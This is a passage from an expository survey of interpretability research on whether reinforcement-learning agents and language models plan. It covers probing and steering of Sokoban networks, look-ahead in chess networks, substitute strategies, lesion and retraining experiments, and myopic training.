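After 100 million training steps, the DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of new levels and the DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. Five thinking steps give each agent 45 extra layer applications, but the DRC(1,9) gained only 0.8 percentage points on medium levels, while the DRC(9,1) gained 5.3. If the researchers tested 1,000 medium levels, as they did for their main agent, a gain of 0.8 points is eight levels. The probes gave a clearer result, since the DRC(1,9)'s decoded plan became more accurate over the 45 extra ticks. Steering the agent with the probe vectors also worked much better than steering it with random vectors.

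The DRC(9,1) has to develop its plans through its layers and from one move to the next. Using probes, the researchers could decode its box plans well in layers 6 to 8 and its agent plans well in layers 8 and 9. It took more moves than the other DRCs to complete its plans. The researchers could also steer it, though they had to multiply the probe vectors by four.

Steering the boxes worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that layers 6 to 8 all represent the plan but only layer 6 can change it. If so, the layer with the most accurate probe isn't necessarily where the network plans.

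### Two ResNets

In a ResNet, any plan has to form through the layers within one move. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict box movements from their nine-block ResNet's activations on 1,000 medium levels. The probe used all the blocks at once, or 1,024 numbers per square, and reached an F1 score of 84.5%. It predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The F1 score is close to the DRC's 86.4%, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the DRC's probe was tested on hard levels and skipped the first five steps of each episode.

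Probes on single layers did much worse. Their scores improved through roughly the first four layers and peaked at 63.9%. Taufeeque and colleagues infer that different layers compute different parts of the plan. A less favourable reading is that the larger probe combines fragments from many layers into routes that the network never puts together.

The ResNet's plan did not improve during an episode, whereas the DRC's improved over the first few steps. One would expect this of the ResNet, because it has to work out its plan from the board again at every move.

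For this ResNet, the researchers report how well the probes predict, but no interventions. Yet they claim a "causal plan representation in a ResNet model" in their introduction, and they conclude in the appendix that their first finding, that the DRC causally represents its plan, also holds for the ResNet. By their own definition, that claim needs an intervention, and the DRC's next-box probe shows why good prediction isn't enough.

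Bush and colleagues intervened on a ResNet with 24 blocks of two convolutions each, trained for 250 million steps. Probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for agent movements up to about the sixteenth. The DRC(9,1) also has box plans in earlier layers than agent plans. The researchers suggest that the ResNet first works out how to move the boxes and then how the agent should walk. The probes became less accurate in later blocks, which could mean that these blocks turn the plan into a choice of move and no longer store it square by square.

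The researchers then steered the ResNet in the same 200 levels of each type, again multiplying the vectors by four. Steering at the first block was very successful for both agent paths and box routes. In later blocks, it was more successful for agent paths than for box routes, which is consistent with the network computing box routes first. In their conference slides, Bush and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that a non-recurrent agent plans across its layers. The evidence comes from one network and specially built levels.

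The success at the first block is puzzling because the probes were more accurate at later ones. Bush and colleagues suggest that the first block forms an initial plan, which is easy to change before later blocks refine it. But a block with two convolutions and no pooling combines information only from nearby squares, so it can't have worked out a long route. An edit there may act more like a change to the board. If the "never" vector makes a square look like a wall, even an agent that doesn't plan might go around it. It would be more convincing to edit the plan around the tenth block and show that the route decoded from the following blocks changes along its whole length.

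Some evidence comes from chess rather than Sokoban. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Jenner and colleagues found representations of the best moves up to three turns ahead in Leela Chess Zero, whose neural network also has no recurrence. Bush and colleagues point out that the chess study investigated only look-ahead, not a wider ability to plan.

### A forecast or a plan

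A probe that predicts an agent's behaviour may be detecting a forecast that the agent does not use to choose its moves. Studies of language models face the same problem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, although the task requires no planning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) adds that a model may represent information about the future simply because it helps with the current prediction.

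Such a forecast helps a Sokoban agent estimate its future reward, which it also learns to do during training. The agent loses points with every step, so the estimate depends partly on how many squares it still has to cross. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe on a whole layer of the DRC could explain at least 97.7% of the variation in the network's reward estimates. They think the probe does this by indirectly counting the squares the agent will step on.

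A network could choose its moves by reacting to local patterns and use a map of its future route only to estimate reward. Editing the map would then change the estimate but not the moves. The results for the nine-block ResNet don't rule this out, because nobody edited its activations. This explanation is much harder to reconcile with the results for the 24-block ResNet, where edits changed the agent's route.

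Steering isn't conclusive either, since a direction vector could directly set the next move. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a more demanding test, in which researchers changed the rhyming word a language model planned to use, and the words before it changed too. In Sokoban, changing the plan for a distant square should change the moves that lead up to it. The "never" vectors come close to this test, because some mark squares the agent hasn't reached yet. For the ResNet, a cleaner test would leave out the direction vector and mark only squares far ahead.

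Another objection is that a network may represent a plan without searching for one. Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively held this view of the DRC in 2024, but their 2025 study found routes competing inside it. Nobody has analysed a Sokoban ResNet in as much detail. A network can plan without search, but it still has to evaluate the consequences of its plan.

The evidence that the ResNet evaluates its plans consists of a few examples. In one level, the plan at the first block sends both boxes on the left to the same target, but in later blocks it sends one of them to a target farther away. In another, the network drops a route to the nearest target that the box can't follow. Bush and colleagues show the plans for four levels at the first move, and the network had a successful plan for two of them by the tenth block.

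These changes look like evaluation, but they might also occur if early blocks guess from nearby squares and later blocks correct the guess as information arrives from the rest of the board. Researchers could test this by removing the network's representation of a wall in a middle block, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in the DRC. If the ResNet then planned a route through the wall, that would show it had been using the wall to rule that route out.

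The 24-block ResNet probably plans, since its routes develop through its layers and editing them changes what the agent does. The nine-block ResNet clearly represents much of its future behaviour, but it remains unclear whether it uses this to choose its moves. Neither study establishes that a ResNet searches.

### The ResNet as a "non-planning" baseline

Some researchers have treated networks without recurrence as examples of agents that don't plan. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared four agents. Two of them, including MuZero, have built-in planning. The third is a DRC, which they call an implicit planner. The fourth is a feedforward convolutional network trained with IMPALA, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They call it a non-planning agent because such agents have no world model or planning algorithm, don't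 behave as if they plan and usually do poorly in games that require planning.

Chung and Krueger also worked on Bush's study, which used IMPALA to train the ResNet that seems to plan. Training with IMPALA therefore doesn't justify the label. The label may still fit the 2024 network, because it trained for only 25 million steps, a tenth as many as the later ResNet.

The 2024 results don't show a clear difference between the supposed planner and non-planner. Chung and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions from the board and its current action, with or without the agent's internal computations. MuZero's plans raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. Activations from the DRC and the feedforward network both improved predictions moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may only describe the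 board in a form that is easier to learn from. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct for either agent.

Behavioural tests can't justify the label either, because feedforward networks fail some of them whether or not they plan. A ResNet always produces the same output for the same board, so it can't use thinking steps to improve its plan or pace to gain time. A researcher who requires either behaviour as evidence of planning will classify every ResNet as a non-planner, however well it plans within a single move.

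A ResNet is a suitable baseline without recurrence, but it may still plan, though less effectively than the DRC. The DRC's lead over it on medium levels therefore doesn't measure how much planning contributes, and a small gap on ordinary levels doesn't show that planning is unnecessary there. To make either claim, researchers need to examine the particular ResNet they trained, since one with fewer layers or less training may solve the levels differently.

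## When the network trained without recurrence succeeds without planning

Some ResNets seem to hold plans, but a network without recurrence could also reach a high score without a plan. It would then be using a substitute strategy, another way of doing the task that a network learns when a component is missing. Two of the four main candidates, computational shortcuts and using the environment as a memory, replace recurrence, and a planner could rely on either. The other two, stored answers and reactive rules, can replace planning itself.

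### Shortcuts through a step-by-step computation

Many computations look as if they need one step per input. A finite-state automaton is the standard example. It has a fixed set of states, reads symbols one at a time, and computes each new state $q_t$ from the previous state and the current symbol $\sigma_t$:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

A recurrent network can follow this rule directly by carrying $q$ from step to step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer of moderate width without recurrence can do the same job on a string of $T$ symbols, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

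The proof treats each symbol as a function that turns any current state into the next one. The first layer combines neighbouring functions in pairs, the next combines the pairs, and so on. Eight symbols need three layers, and a hundred need about seven. For a large class of automata, roughly those that can be built from counters and resettable memory cells, a fixed number of layers is enough for strings of any length. For other automata, the number of layers must grow with the length of the string, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

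One layer is enough to compute parity, which is whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far. The table shows the parity after each digit of the string 1 0 1 1 0, with 1 for odd and 0 for even.

| Symbol read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent method: flip a stored bit at every 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut, first part: count the 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
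| Shortcut, second part: is the count odd? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Attention lets all positions count the symbols before them in parallel. The layer's feedforward part then classifies each count as odd or even. An ordinary feedforward network has no general rule for oddness, so it has to learn the answer for each count separately.

If the network trains only on strings of up to five symbols, it learns the right answers for counts from 0 to 5. On the string 1 1 0 1 1 1 1, the count reaches 6 at the last symbol. The network never saw that count in training, so it could answer either way. The recurrent method still works because it only has to flip the bit once more for the last symbol.

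Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in trained networks. They trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata with strings of 100 symbols, and for every automaton the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of states right on new strings. But accuracy on parity fell when the proportion of 1s differed from that in training, and fell sharply on longer strings. An LSTM made no errors in either test. The LSTM also did much better when the training data included only a few of the correct states, so a network without recurrence may need to see more of them to learn the same task.

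One of their examples is a little closer to Sokoban. A token moves left or right along a line of squares with a wall at each end, and a move into a wall does nothing. To compute where the token ends up, a network only has to find the token's last contact with a wall and add up the moves since then. Two layers can do this for a line of any length. In a trained network, some attention heads picked out the most recent contact with each wall, although the researchers don't claim that trained networks follow their proofs in general.

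This isn't planning, because the string of symbols determines every state and the network has nothing to choose. But the result weakens the argument that a network with few layers can't foresee the outcome of many Sokoban pushes because it can't simulate them one by one. A shortcut might let the network predict the outcome directly, and it could use that prediction whether or not it plans. However, the proofs cover only tracking a given sequence, and a Sokoban player has to find one. They also rely on attention, which reaches the whole string in one layer, while a ResNet's small filters reach only nearby squares.

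### A planner's answers stored in the weights

A network can also learn from a planner's answers. In the best-known example, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations, to score every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. At 50 milliseconds per move, the scoring took about 24 years of computing time. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the 15.3 billion scores. During play, the network scores each legal move once and the agent makes the highest-scoring one.

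The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that supplied the scores. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in training, so the network wasn't simply recalling them. It was weaker than that version of Stockfish in a tournament between engines, with a rating of 2299 against 2711.

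Stockfish searched when the researchers prepared the training data, so the network may not need to search. Alternatively, the network may have learned to look ahead in order to predict Stockfish's scores. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a transformer could repeat a computation across its layers. They found that deeper networks played better, up to about 16 layers, but this is consistent with both explanations.

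Later work on Leela Chess Zero offers more direct evidence. Leela's policy network also learns from a search, since it is trained to predict how often a tree search visited each move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network without its search. They replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered board and measured how much this lowered the network's probability of choosing the right move.

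The square where the player's own next move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, no other square had nearly as large an effect on average. A simple probe could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy.

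Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) also report that the network reasons about several possibilities in parallel.

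A sceptic can reply that the network has learned long patterns. A pattern such as "sacrifice the knight here, the pawn takes it, the rook gives mate there" includes the squares of later moves, so these squares would matter even to a network that only recognised the pattern. The choice of puzzles makes this harder to settle. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, because look-ahead was especially likely in those. They don't claim that Leela uses look-ahead in every position. The evidence for look-ahead in these puzzles is good, but much of Leela's strength in ordinary positions could still come from patterns.

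Even when a network looks ahead, the result doesn't always decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner's team had found were still present. Most of these winning moves were sacrifices, and the late layers increasingly shifted the choice toward safer play. When the researchers steered the network against this shift, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. Finding look-ahead inside a network therefore doesn't establish that the network's score depends on it.

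The training target also affects how deep a checkmate a network can find without search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes further training of a chess network from the same family, with rewards for winning games without search. It reports that the plainest form of this training improved performance on short checkmates but cut performance on mates at depth five to 7% of its earlier level. Keeping exploration close to the network's original move choices largely prevented the loss.

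Most Sokoban agents in this literature learn from reward alone, so they have no planner to copy. If an experimenter saved time by training the memoryless network to imitate a solver or the recurrent network, a small difference in scores might show only that the memoryless network had copied the decisions it was trained to imitate.

### Reactive rules

A reactive rule maps what the agent sees directly to an action. For example, a person can get out of any maze whose walls are all connected by keeping one hand on the wall, without a map or any idea of the route. Sokoban has similarly useful rules, such as never pushing a box into a corner that has no target, or pushing a box onto a target whenever the target is one square away and the push is possible. A network that has learned enough of these rules could solve many easy levels.

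Sandmann and colleagues' method shows what such rules look like in chess. It reads out a layer's preferred move by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, which amounts to a lesion. In one puzzle, the network's input stage, where no information has yet passed between squares, favoured queen moves. Early layers favoured captures, later ones favoured checks, and only the final output found the winning knight sacrifice. In a tournament between the layers, the input stage was rated 351, the layer two thirds of the way through the network 1082, and the final output 2268.

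A shallow network can do better than those ratings, because the early layers were trained as parts of a deep network. Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller networks of different depths from scratch, keeping the total number of parameters constant.

| Layers | Chose Stockfish's best move | Solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 44.3% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 60.7% | 79.5% |
| 16 | 61.6% | 81.3% |

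A two-layer network has little room to work through moves and replies, yet it chose the best move about five sixths as often as the 16-layer one. It fell much further behind on puzzles, where one mistake spoils the solution and the right move is often surprising. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, so training was probably somewhat erratic and small differences in the table don't mean much. Still, testing on ordinary positions can make a shallow network look almost as good as a deep one.

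The most likely example in Sokoban is the memoryless DRC(1,1) that Guez and colleagues used to filter their levels. It solved most ordinary levels with very little serial computation, but they didn't examine how it chose its moves, so it is only a plausible example.

An experimenter could test for local rules with pairs of levels that look the same around the first box but differ far away and need different first pushes. A network that reacts only to the area around the box will make the same push in both. One that uses the whole board can get both right, but it may only have learned a rule that covers more of the board. Varying the distant part in many ways that never occurred in training would be a stronger test, because a network that computes the consequences of its pushes should adapt to most of the changes.

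### The environment as a memory

An agent without memory can use the results of its past actions if they remain visible. Suppose a Sokoban agent needs to push a box to the right. Once it has walked around to the box's left side, its position shows what it was about to do, and a simple rule such as "if there is a box to your right and a free square beyond it, push" is enough to continue. After the push, the agent is again to the left of the box, so the same rule applies, and it can make a long series of pushes without storing the series anywhere.

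In some environments, an agent could deliberately leave marks, for instance by dropping an object on every square it has visited. Sokoban is badly suited to this, because the agent can move only boxes, and a misplaced box can make the level unsolvable.

The environment records only what the agent's actions visibly change. This limits the chess agent of Ruoss and colleagues, which sees the current position but not its earlier moves. In an overwhelmingly good position, several winning moves can all get the highest possible score. In one game, the agent could have forced checkmate in three moves but started a line that needed five. Because the board doesn't show which line the agent has begun, the agent may switch back and forth between lines and sometimes fails to win at all. The researchers dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them had a predicted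 chance of winning above 99%.

The agent also can't tell when it is repeating a position, because the position doesn't show how often it has occurred. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, so the researchers added a separate check that lowers the score of any move that would cause such a draw. Both repairs make up for a little of the missing memory. Anyone who compares agents with and without memory should report repairs like these, because they reduce the retraining gap.

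An experimenter could test whether a Sokoban agent relies on its position by pausing a level and moving the player to another square it could have walked to. If the boxes stay where they are, the puzzle is essentially the same. In a level where the boxes have to go in a certain order, an agent that can work out the order from the board should return to the right box, while an agent guided by its position may start on whichever box is now closest. A network without memory could also pass this test, such as a ResNet that makes a new plan at every move.

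### More boxes and fewer training levels

The tests above target particular substitutes for planning. Researchers more often use general tests, changing the puzzles and measuring how much performance drops. An agent that works out the consequences of its moves should cope with a new arrangement as long as the rules stay the same, while one that relies on stored answers or familiar patterns should do worse as the puzzles become less familiar.

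Guez and colleagues ran two such tests on the DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1). In the first, they trained the agents on levels with four boxes and tested them with up to seven on a board of the same size. In the second, they trained the agents on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000 and measured the generalisation gap, which is the share of training levels an agent solves minus the share of new levels it solves.

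| Test | DRC(3,3) | DRC(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with seven boxes | 3.5 points | 18.5 points |
| Levels solved with seven boxes | above 90% | under 80% |
| Generalisation gap after training on 10,000 levels | 6.5 points | 33.5 points |

Both agents are recurrent and carry their state from move to move, so the large differences between them don't show the effect of removing recurrence. The DRC(3,3) has more layers and ticks, which give it about 300,000 more parameters and roughly three times as much computation. The results therefore reflect capacity and ticks together and can't separate the two. Guez and colleagues don't report either test for the ResNet, so the results don't show how a network without memory would have done.

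They also don't show that the DRC(1,1) fails to plan. It also paces less when given thinking steps, so it may be making plans that are shorter or less reliable.

I2A, the agent with a built-in simulator, is a stronger example. According to Guez and colleagues, earlier work had found that it lost 34% when it went from four boxes to seven. That is far more than the DRC(1,1) lost. A planner can do poorly on new puzzles because its model is inaccurate or it has too little time.

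Agents trained on only 1,000 levels also solved fewer of the training levels themselves. Guez and colleagues think that a small set contains too few easy levels for an agent to learn from before it moves on to harder ones. An agent could then do badly mainly because it rarely succeeded during training, rather than because it generalises poorly.

To avoid this problem, they also trained both networks to imitate an expert, so neither had to discover solutions by trial and error. The two made similar numbers of errors on small training sets, but the DRC(3,3) predicted the expert's moves better on new levels. They found a very similar pattern with reinforcement learning in Boxworld, a game where the agent must open locked boxes in the right order. So the larger network's advantage seems real, whatever its cause, and isn't limited to Sokoban.

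### Larger boards

The DRC's convolutional layers can run on a board of any size, but its output network accepts only 10 by 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output network with probes that read the next move at every square, and combined the probes' outputs into one decision, without retraining the recurrent core. They then tried the modified agent on a collection of levels made by people, many with more than four boxes.

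| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

Some of the levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of anything in training, which would be hard to explain by stored answers to familiar boards. The share of levels solved falls as levels get larger, but larger levels also tend to be harder puzzles, and the new output stage makes mistakes. That stage chose the right move only 77.9% of the time on medium levels of the normal size. So the table can't show how much of the decline comes from the core of the network.

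Zig-zag levels give a cleaner test, because they are easy to understand and differ only in length. The DRC agent solved them up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it got. The DRC is the network with the best evidence of planning, and it fails here because its path activations fade over long routes. Networks that plan can therefore fail generalisation tests too, and a sharp limit on size does not prove that a network has memorised routes of a certain length or works without a plan.

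### Changed starting positions and goals

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's best moves and then had it play two chess variants it had never seen. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The transformer played a tournament in each variant against five weakened versions of a search engine, and also played people and bots on Lichess.

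| Game | Place among six players | Rating relative to tournament average | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | +88 | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 5th | −110 | 1571 |
| Horde | 6th | −350 | 1178 |

Shuffling the pieces seems to have made no difference to the transformer's results on Lichess, but in the tournament against the engines it dropped from third place to fifth. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on familiar openings and patterns, so the transformer's opponents on Lichess got worse along with it. The engines search the same way in both games. If this explanation is right, the tournament is the better measure. Similarly, a stable gap between two Sokoban networks might mean only that both got worse. A conventional solver would provide a fixed standard.

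The Horde result is harder to interpret because the goal changes when the transformer plays Black. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde at all because it searches for a checkmate that doesn't exist, so the researchers had to use a version adapted to chess variants. Even an excellent planner does badly with the wrong goal, so tests for planning should change the puzzle's layout but keep its rules and goal the same.

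The transformer's results also varied with the kind of novelty. On puzzles with combinations of pieces that the researchers had removed from its training data, it found Stockfish's best move 67.7% of the time, against 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks, it did so only 2% of the time, though 90.2% of its moves were still legal. It could apply the rules in almost any position, but it could choose good moves only in positions that weren't too unusual. The conclusion from a single test would have depended on which positions it used, so researchers should use several tests, with gradually increasing changes.

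### What equal scores leave open

Suppose a memoryless network matches the original on ordinary levels, and further tests show that it relies on reactive rules. Then a network can perform that well on ordinary levels without planning. The original may still plan, but the possibility that it uses the same rules has to be ruled out. If the two networks differ only in whether their state is reset, the original could have learned those rules by ignoring its memory, and the reward would not have favoured planning over rules that work equally well.

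Testing both networks on less familiar levels can narrow this down. If they do equally well on levels with four boxes but the original does much better on levels with seven, they don't solve the puzzles in quite the same way. The original might plan, or it might have learned rules that apply more widely. If they also do equally well with seven boxes, they may share a method, or they may use different methods that happen to work equally well.

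Comparing the networks level by level is more informative than comparing averages, because two networks that each solve 95% of levels may fail on different ones. If the networks share a set of rules, they should often make the same wrong push, even where several other mistakes were possible. Finding this would be a reason to doubt that the original's score comes from planning. If their mistakes have little in common, the memoryless network's rules are a poor guide to what the original is doing.

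## Combining the designs in one study

A network lesioned at test time has no chance to adapt, and training without memory produces a different network. Researchers learn more by running both designs, as long as the networks they compare are otherwise similar.

*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) reports both a lesion effect and a retraining gap for a recurrent agent that defends the goal in robot air hockey and sometimes loses track of the puck. During blackouts of 400 milliseconds, the agent normally saved 96.0% of shots, but it saved only 50.2% when the researchers reset its state as the blackout began, a lesion effect of 45.8 points. In a separate run, it saved 96.9%, while the best of three policies trained without memory saved 33.3%, a retraining gap of 63.6 points. The lack of memory can't explain the whole gap, because the memoryless policies were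 also trained by a different method and did about 9 points worse even without a blackout.

Other designs change fewer things at once. An experimenter can let a lesioned network adapt, keep the memory but stop the network from learning what to store in it, or vary recurrence separately during training and at test.

### Fine-tuning after a lesion

In this design the experimenter disables a component of a trained network, keeps it disabled and resumes training. Let $J_k$ be the network's performance after $k$ further training steps, so that $J_0$ is its performance right after the lesion. Let $J_k^{\text{on}}$ be the performance of the intact network after the same further training. The share of the loss that the network has recovered is then

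$$R(k) = \frac{J_k - J_0}{J_k^{\text{on}} - J_0}$$

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) published recovery curves for small language models that find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They zeroed the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, then retrained the model. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons from one of the models. The table gives F1 scores for all types of name. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

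| | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| Right after removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

In two epochs, DistilBERT regained almost 98% of what it had lost. The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret because removing random neurons did more harm than removing the supposedly important ones, and the model took longer to recover. DistilGPT2 also ended up well above its original score after losing its place-name neurons. The original fine-tuning had lasted only three epochs, so the model was probably still improving, and an intact model might have gained as much from eight more epochs. $R(k)$ therefore compares the lesioned network with an intact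 one that gets the same extra training.

*μVLA* (2026) shows how much such a control can matter. It added recurrent memory to a trained robot-control model during fine-tuning, the reverse of a lesion, and the success rate rose from 0.42 to 0.84. It also changed the order in which the model saw its training data, and that change without the memory raised the rate to 0.48.

Fast recovery is weak evidence that a component was unimportant, because recovery speed also depends on how easily training can repair the network. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed a quarter of the filters in one layer from each of five copies of an image classifier. The initial drop in accuracy varied by up to 30 percentage points, but after one epoch of retraining the classifiers were within about a point of their original accuracy.

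The experimenter can learn more by limiting which weights are retrained after a lesion. Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026), in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, attached a feedforward module to a recurrent network and trained the two together on memory tasks. Silencing the module afterwards lowered accuracy by 37 points on one task and by 45 on another, to near chance. To test whether the recurrent part still held the answers in a form the output layer could no longer use, they retrained only the output layer. Accuracy did not recover. Purely recurrent networks of the same size, trained without the module from the start, did learn the tasks, though more slowly and only up to lower levels of difficulty. The trained network therefore relied on the module far more than the tasks required.

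The same test would work for a DRC whose state the experimenter resets at every step. If retraining only the small output network restores most of the lost performance, the recurrent layers were still producing a usable plan or set of reactions within each move, but the output network had been mapping it to the wrong actions. If performance returns only when all the weights can change, probes can show whether the network has learned to fit its planning into a single move or has learned reactive rules. If it now plans within a single move, the plan decoded at the last tick of the first move should be more complete than before fine-tuning, which need not be true if it learned reactive rules.

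### Blocking the signal that teaches a network to store

An experimenter can also leave a network's memory intact but block the part of training that teaches it what to store. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) developed this design, which they call myopic training, for transformers. Transformers predict each token (a word or part of one) using activations stored at earlier positions.

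During normal training, the activations at position $i$ affect the error $\ell_i$ of the prediction made there and the errors $\ell_j$ of all later predictions that read them. If $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights used at position $i$, the full training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \Big( \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j \Big)$$

Myopic training removes the inner sum, so it does not adjust a position's computation to help later positions. The network can still read everything it stored earlier.

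Wu and colleagues wanted to distinguish between two explanations for why a model's activations contain information about words it has yet to produce. One is "pre-caching", in which the model computes things it doesn't need for the current prediction in order to use them later. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which the model computes only what helps the current prediction, and this happens to help later ones too. Myopic training prevents deliberate pre-caching, so the amount by which the myopic model does worse, called the myopia gap, estimates how much pre-caching improves the model's predictions.

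They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. It should output $x_n$ when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it is on. This is easy if every position has already computed its own sine, but very hard if one position must compute ten sines at once. The normal model learned to compute the sines in advance, even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines were never needed. Its error, scaled for how often the switch was on, was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic model's error was between 0.97 and 1.26, little better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

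The result was very different on ordinary text. GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, had a loss (average prediction error) of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier positions therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and only 0.12 of that reduction (about 6%) depended on learning to store information for later.

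Wu and colleagues then compared normal and myopic training in eight Pythia language models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the myopia gap grew with model size. The true gaps could be larger, because the models were already fully trained when the experiment began. They could already have learned pre-caching, and fairly brief myopic training on short texts may not have erased it.

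The myopia gap has the same limitation as the retraining gap, since it compares two networks and reveals little about either one. To study the normal GPT-2, Wu and colleagues froze its stored activations and trained a second model to read them and optimize only the present prediction. The second model's loss was 3.26, so preparing for the future raised the normal model's loss on the present prediction by only about 0.02.

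### Later work on myopic training

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 after myopic training and 2.53 after normal training. This is surprising given the finding that the gap grows with model size. The two studies used different texts. Rofin and colleagues also stopped later predictions from training the weights that prepare stored activations for reading, whereas Wu and colleagues did not. This stricter restriction may account for part of the larger gap.

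Rofin and colleagues also identified what they call circuit sharing, a way for a network to store useful information without any signal from later positions. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps the present prediction at some positions will tend to occur at others too, where it may only become useful later. A DRC also reuses its weights at every move, so blocking the signal won't necessarily keep plans out of its state.

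In Gemma 2, a larger language model, they found that features with more influence on later predictions tended to be less informative about upcoming words. This negative correlation supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The training task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models prepare for later tokens when they train on tasks that require it.

If storing and predicting compete for the same activations, separating them should help. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer two passes per token, one to store information and one to predict. Its advantage over a standard model grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.7 billion. The extra pass accounts for all of this growth, because the separated model beat a control with the extra pass but no separation by about 0.02 at every size.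 The two roles thus seem to compete, but only slightly.

Memory can depend more on this training signal in agents that act. Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, trained transformers to fly a simulated quadrotor along a moving path. When the controller couldn't see its own velocity, it had to work it out from stored positions. In that setting, controllers trained without memory had 107% more error than the full version. Controllers that could read their memory but got no training signal through it had 34% more, so roughly a third of the benefit of memory came from learning what to store. When velocity was visible, removing either the memory or its training signal made no real difference.

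In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) come closest to fully combining the designs. Their agent compresses its experience into a short summary, which it rewrites every 32 steps. At test time, clearing the summary removed its benefit, and replacing it with one from another task steered the agent towards that task. They also trained one version with the summary cleared every 32 steps and, for a card-counting task, another that received no later signal about how to write the summary. Comparing these two versions on that task would show how much a summary helps an agent that never learned what to write in it.

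### Loops in training and loops at test

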